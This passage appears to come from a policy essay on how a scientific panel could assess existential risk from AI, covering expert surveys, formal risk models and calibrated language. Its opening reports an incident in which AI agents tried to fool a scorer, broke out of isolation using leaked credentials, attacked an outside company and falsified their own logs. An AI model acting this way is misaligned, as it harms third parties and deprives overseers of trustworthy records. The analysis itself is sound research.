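The agents soon worked out how to produce the answers ExploitGym required. But they wrongly believed that the automated scorer would also check how they had found them, so hundreds of agents joined projects to fool it. Some risked ruining their own tasks by running experiments to gather information for the others. On 10 July an agent found Hugging Face credentials exposed on the internet, and by the next afternoon the agents were running their own code on the company's servers, mainly hoping to learn how the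 scorer worked.

About 700 agents took part. Of the 533 that had already been on the board for at least four hours, more than 90% joined in, although agents recognised in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task and unethical. Activity fell sharply on 12 July, when many of the agents' runs ended for reasons METR does not know.

The incident is strong evidence that AI agents can get round their isolation, organise themselves and attack an outside company without anyone telling them to. The agents in the incident also learned to falsify parts of the record of their own actions. METR found falsified entries in at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts. All the entries it found were small and obvious tests, but it may have missed subtler ones.

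It is much weaker evidence that AI systems want to escape human control, because the agents were trying to get a passing score. The short summary *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) adds that they only rarely seemed motivated to deceive people. However, a system can do great damage without seeking power, and these agents went to extraordinary lengths for a trivial goal.

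The investigation also had limits that an assessment would have to report:

- **Scope.** OpenAI set the dates it covered. The investigators did not study how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, or whether the agents would have done worse in other circumstances.
- **Control of the text.** OpenAI could remove any information that was not public. METR says that OpenAI removed nothing important to its conclusions, except where the report notes it.
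- **Access.** The investigators spent six days at OpenAI and could not run the main model involved. There was so much material that they relied heavily on AI agents, which are often unreliable, to analyse it.
- **Incentives.** METR took no payment but accepted free computing credits. It acknowledges that it was aware, while drafting, that its report might discourage companies from inviting outside investigators in future.

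IPCC authors could probably cite METR's report as the work of a research institute, but the panel's ban on blogs would exclude Greenblatt's summary. They could not examine the transcripts themselves.

According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents acted against their users' intentions, left test environments or faked results. These incidents show that problems like the Hugging Face attack recur, but they do not give a rate, because nobody has published how many times agents ran without incident.

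### What experts believe

Surveys give numbers for existential risk itself. AI researchers in a large 2023 survey estimated how likely AI was to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, compares their answers with those of 241 language models. *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, an article on the Czech technology site SMARTmania, gives the results of a survey that the research group AI Impacts ran in December 2024 and published in September 2026. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) put a similar question to an audience at Harvard.

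The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* covers a different outcome, a catastrophe caused by AI in which more than 10% of the world's people die within five years. Its expert panel answered in May and June 2026.

| Who answered | Outcome | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,321 AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or similar disempowerment | 5% | 16.2% |
| 1,489 people in the AI Impacts survey, 2024 | Extinction or similar disempowerment | 10% | 18% |
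| Audience at a Harvard event | Extinction or similar disempowerment | Between 40% and 60% | 50.5% |
| 241 language models, 2026 | Extinction or similar disempowerment | 10% | 10.2% |
| Expert panel, if AI progress is slow | AI kills over 10% of people by 2100 | 2% | – |
| Expert panel, if AI progress is rapid | AI kills over 10% of people by 2100 | 10% | – |

The researchers disagree widely, which the averages do not show. In 2023 the middle 90% of their answers ran from 0% to 70%, and the mean was more than three times the median because a minority gave very high figures. The median doubled in the later survey, but only about a tenth of the people AI Impacts contacted replied. If worried researchers were more likely to reply, the figures are too high.

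The answer also depends on who is asked and how the question is worded. The Harvard audience, who had chosen to attend an event about AI risk, gave a mean estimate about three times that of the researchers. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that researchers' median date for human-level AI moved by more than 69 years when the question was about the full automation of labour instead.

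Different panels can also give answers that are hard to reconcile. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts rated 24 risks over three rounds. They gave 18 of the risks a more than 10% chance each of a catastrophic outcome by 2030, such as a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, if nothing changed. If those risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be above 85%. The median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute panel gave only a 62% chance of an AI-driven event that kills 50 people or causes $100 billion in damage by 2050. The risks overlap and the definitions differ, but the gap is too wide for a government to treat either figure as a measurement.

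The language models' answers vary far less than people's, with the middle 90% falling between 3.5% and 15.8%. Kauk warns against treating this as independent evidence, because the answers probably reflect published surveys and other human writing that the models were trained on. An official who asked several chatbots about the risk might therefore wrongly conclude that researchers agree.

Surveys do support the more modest finding that many AI researchers do not think the risk is negligible. Forecasters can also build a track record on questions that will be answered soon, such as how much money people will lose to cybercrime next year. No one knows whether forecasters who are good at those questions are also good at predicting extinction.

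### What formal risk models still lack

A formal risk model breaks a disaster into steps, estimates a probability for each and combines them. Nuclear engineers, who could list the ways a pump or valve might fail, did this in a 1975 study of reactor accidents. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* explains that the method fits AI poorly because general-purpose systems work in open-ended settings and can fail in ways nobody has listed.

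When a catastrophe depends on several steps, small uncertainties about each step compound into a large uncertainty about the result. If a catastrophe requires four independent steps, each with a probability somewhere between 10% and 50%, the probability of the whole chain lies between 0.01% and 6.25%. The upper figure is more than 600 times the lower one.

The steps are also unlikely to be independent, because an AI system that is good at one is probably good at the others. When each step has a 30% probability, the probability of the whole chain is 0.8% if the steps are independent and 30% if they always succeed or fail together. Most current models assume independence. Modelling the links is hard because the number of pairs grows quickly, from ten among five quantities to 45 among ten.

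A model also covers only the scenarios its builders thought of. Workshop participants suggested that many current estimates may therefore be lower bounds on the total risk. This is particularly likely for loss of control, because there are no historical cases that could help identify the missing scenarios.

The most fundamental problem is validating the models. Insurers can check a flood model against flood records, but there are no records of AI catastrophes to check a model against. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* suggests testing parts of a model instead, for example by giving novice hackers access to an AI system and measuring how much it helps them. It also recommends combining several models, as climate scientists do. But one of the methods it cites for this gives more weight to models that have predicted well in the past, and no model of AI catastrophe has such a record.

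Some modellers now use language models in place of scarce human experts. The workshop paper warns that this is circular, because the tools estimating the risk are the same kind of system as those posing it. Kauk's results add a practical reason for caution, since ten language models might all just repeat the published survey figures.

Economists use existential risk differently. Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, imagine a planner who weighs the wealth that very advanced AI could create against the chance that it ends humanity. They find that even a low risk justifies heavy spending on AI safety, and that the planner may prefer not to build such AI if the risk cannot be eliminated.

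Such a calculation assumes a probability of extinction and multiplies it by the value of the future that people would lose, so raising the probability from 0.1% to 10% makes the expected loss a hundred times larger. The result also depends on how much people gain from extra wealth. If wealth can improve life only up to a limit, no amount of it compensates for a serious risk of extinction. Without such a limit, great enough wealth can outweigh the risk, although the planner would still pay a lot to reduce it.

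The model is useful for working out what follows from a given probability, but a government can't use it to choose that probability. A panel required to be neutral on policy also could not adopt Growiec and Prettner's conclusion that the world spends too little on AI safety.

### The IPCC's own record on catastrophe

The IPCC has had trouble assessing extreme outcomes even in climate science. In 2022 Luke Kemp and co-authors called on it to write a special report on catastrophic climate change, partly to encourage research on outcomes they thought scientists had neglected. The only special report planned for AR7 is about cities, a subject governments chose in 2016.

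Benjamin Preston of the research institute RAND, a coordinating lead author of the Fifth and Sixth Assessments, made a similar appeal as work on AR7 began. In *IPCC's Next Assessment Needs to Tackle the Complexities of Catastrophic Risk*, published in Modern Diplomacy, he notes that AR6 seldom uses the words "catastrophic" or "existential" in more than 10,000 pages and does not define them. He suggests three reasons: what counts as a catastrophe is partly a value judgement, authors may be toning down what they read, and scientists lack agreed terms for the most extreme risks.

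Preston wants AR7 to define these terms, pay more attention to high-end scenarios and trace how the effects of climate change could grow into a global disaster. The AR7 chapter on abrupt change will meet only part of that request. Physics can help estimate how fast an ice sheet might collapse, but not whether the resulting migration would lead to war.

None of Preston's three proposals requires estimating the probability of extinction, so the IPCC's struggle to assess catastrophe after more than three decades of work on climate does not show that an AI panel would fail. An AI panel could also define its terms, describe the steps that would lead to disaster, and report which of those steps researchers have observed.

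### Waiting, reporting the disagreement or giving a number

A panel could protect its credibility by saying nothing about existential risk until the evidence is stronger, and on some questions the evidence is improving quickly. But only an existential catastrophe itself would provide conclusive evidence, and the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI warns that clear evidence may arrive too late to act on. Silence would also leave officials to rely on newspapers, chatbots and AI companies. Khlaaf's demand for testable claims is a good reason to keep the panel to specific claims, and it applies equally to anyone who says that the risk is practically zero.

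A panel could give a probability of existential catastrophe from AI. This could help officials decide how much to spend on safety, since words such as "serious" mean different things to different people. The IPCC's guidance accepts formal surveys of experts as a basis for probabilities. But a single figure would hide a range of estimates from 0% to 70%, and journalists would probably repeat it without its definition or date. Probabilities make more sense for smaller events, such as an AI accident that kills 50 people, because forecasters can be scored on them.

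The third option, reporting the disagreement and stating the confidence in each part, fits the evidence best. The authors would have to explain why experts disagree, since reporting only that they do would be of little use. For example, some researchers think that behaviour like that of the ExploitGym agents will become more dangerous as systems improve, while others think that most routes from a computer to human extinction would fail in the physical world. The authors could also publish the full range of survey answers, labelled as opinion.

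### Calibrated language tried on a claim about loss of control

In September 2026 the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano said he now saw a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term" (quoted in Chivers, 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*). IPCC authors could not use that statement as it stands, because "meaningful" and "very near term" have no fixed meaning. They would have to choose a date, such as the end of 2030, and separate what has happened from what might happen.

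An author team might rate the parts like this:

| Statement | Evidence | Agreement | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI agents have acted outside their instructions | Robust | High | High confidence |
| Agents can organise themselves to get round restrictions without being told to | Medium, mostly from one closely studied case | High | Medium confidence |
| Such behaviour will become harder to control as systems become more capable | Limited | Medium | Low confidence |
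| People will permanently lose control of AI systems by the end of 2030 | Limited | Low | No confidence level |

Other authors might rate some of these statements a step higher or lower. Rating each statement separately still prevents readers from mistaking strong evidence for the first as evidence for the last. It would also have helped the UN AI Panel with its warning about loss of control, which is close to the third statement.

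The method fails for the fourth statement, which matters most. The IPCC's rules allow no confidence level when evidence is limited and agreement is low, so assessors would have no basis for using a likelihood term, even "about as likely as not".

Using the surveys would not solve the problem. Their question covers more than loss of control and has no deadline, and the researchers' answers range from "exceptionally unlikely" to "likely". If the authors took the median of 5% or 10%, the matching term on the IPCC's scale would be "very unlikely", which sounds reassuring and would also cover a risk of 1%. For an outcome this severe, authors with a defensible estimate would need to give the number.

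Without one, they could follow the IPCC's advice for poorly understood processes and explain what the outcome depends on. They might write that evidence is limited and agreement is low, and that the outcome depends on how capable AI systems become, whether they pursue goals that people did not give them, and whether developers can detect and stop them. A minister could easily misread "limited evidence, low agreement" as "low risk", so the authors would also have to state that the rating describes how little researchers know, not how large the danger is.
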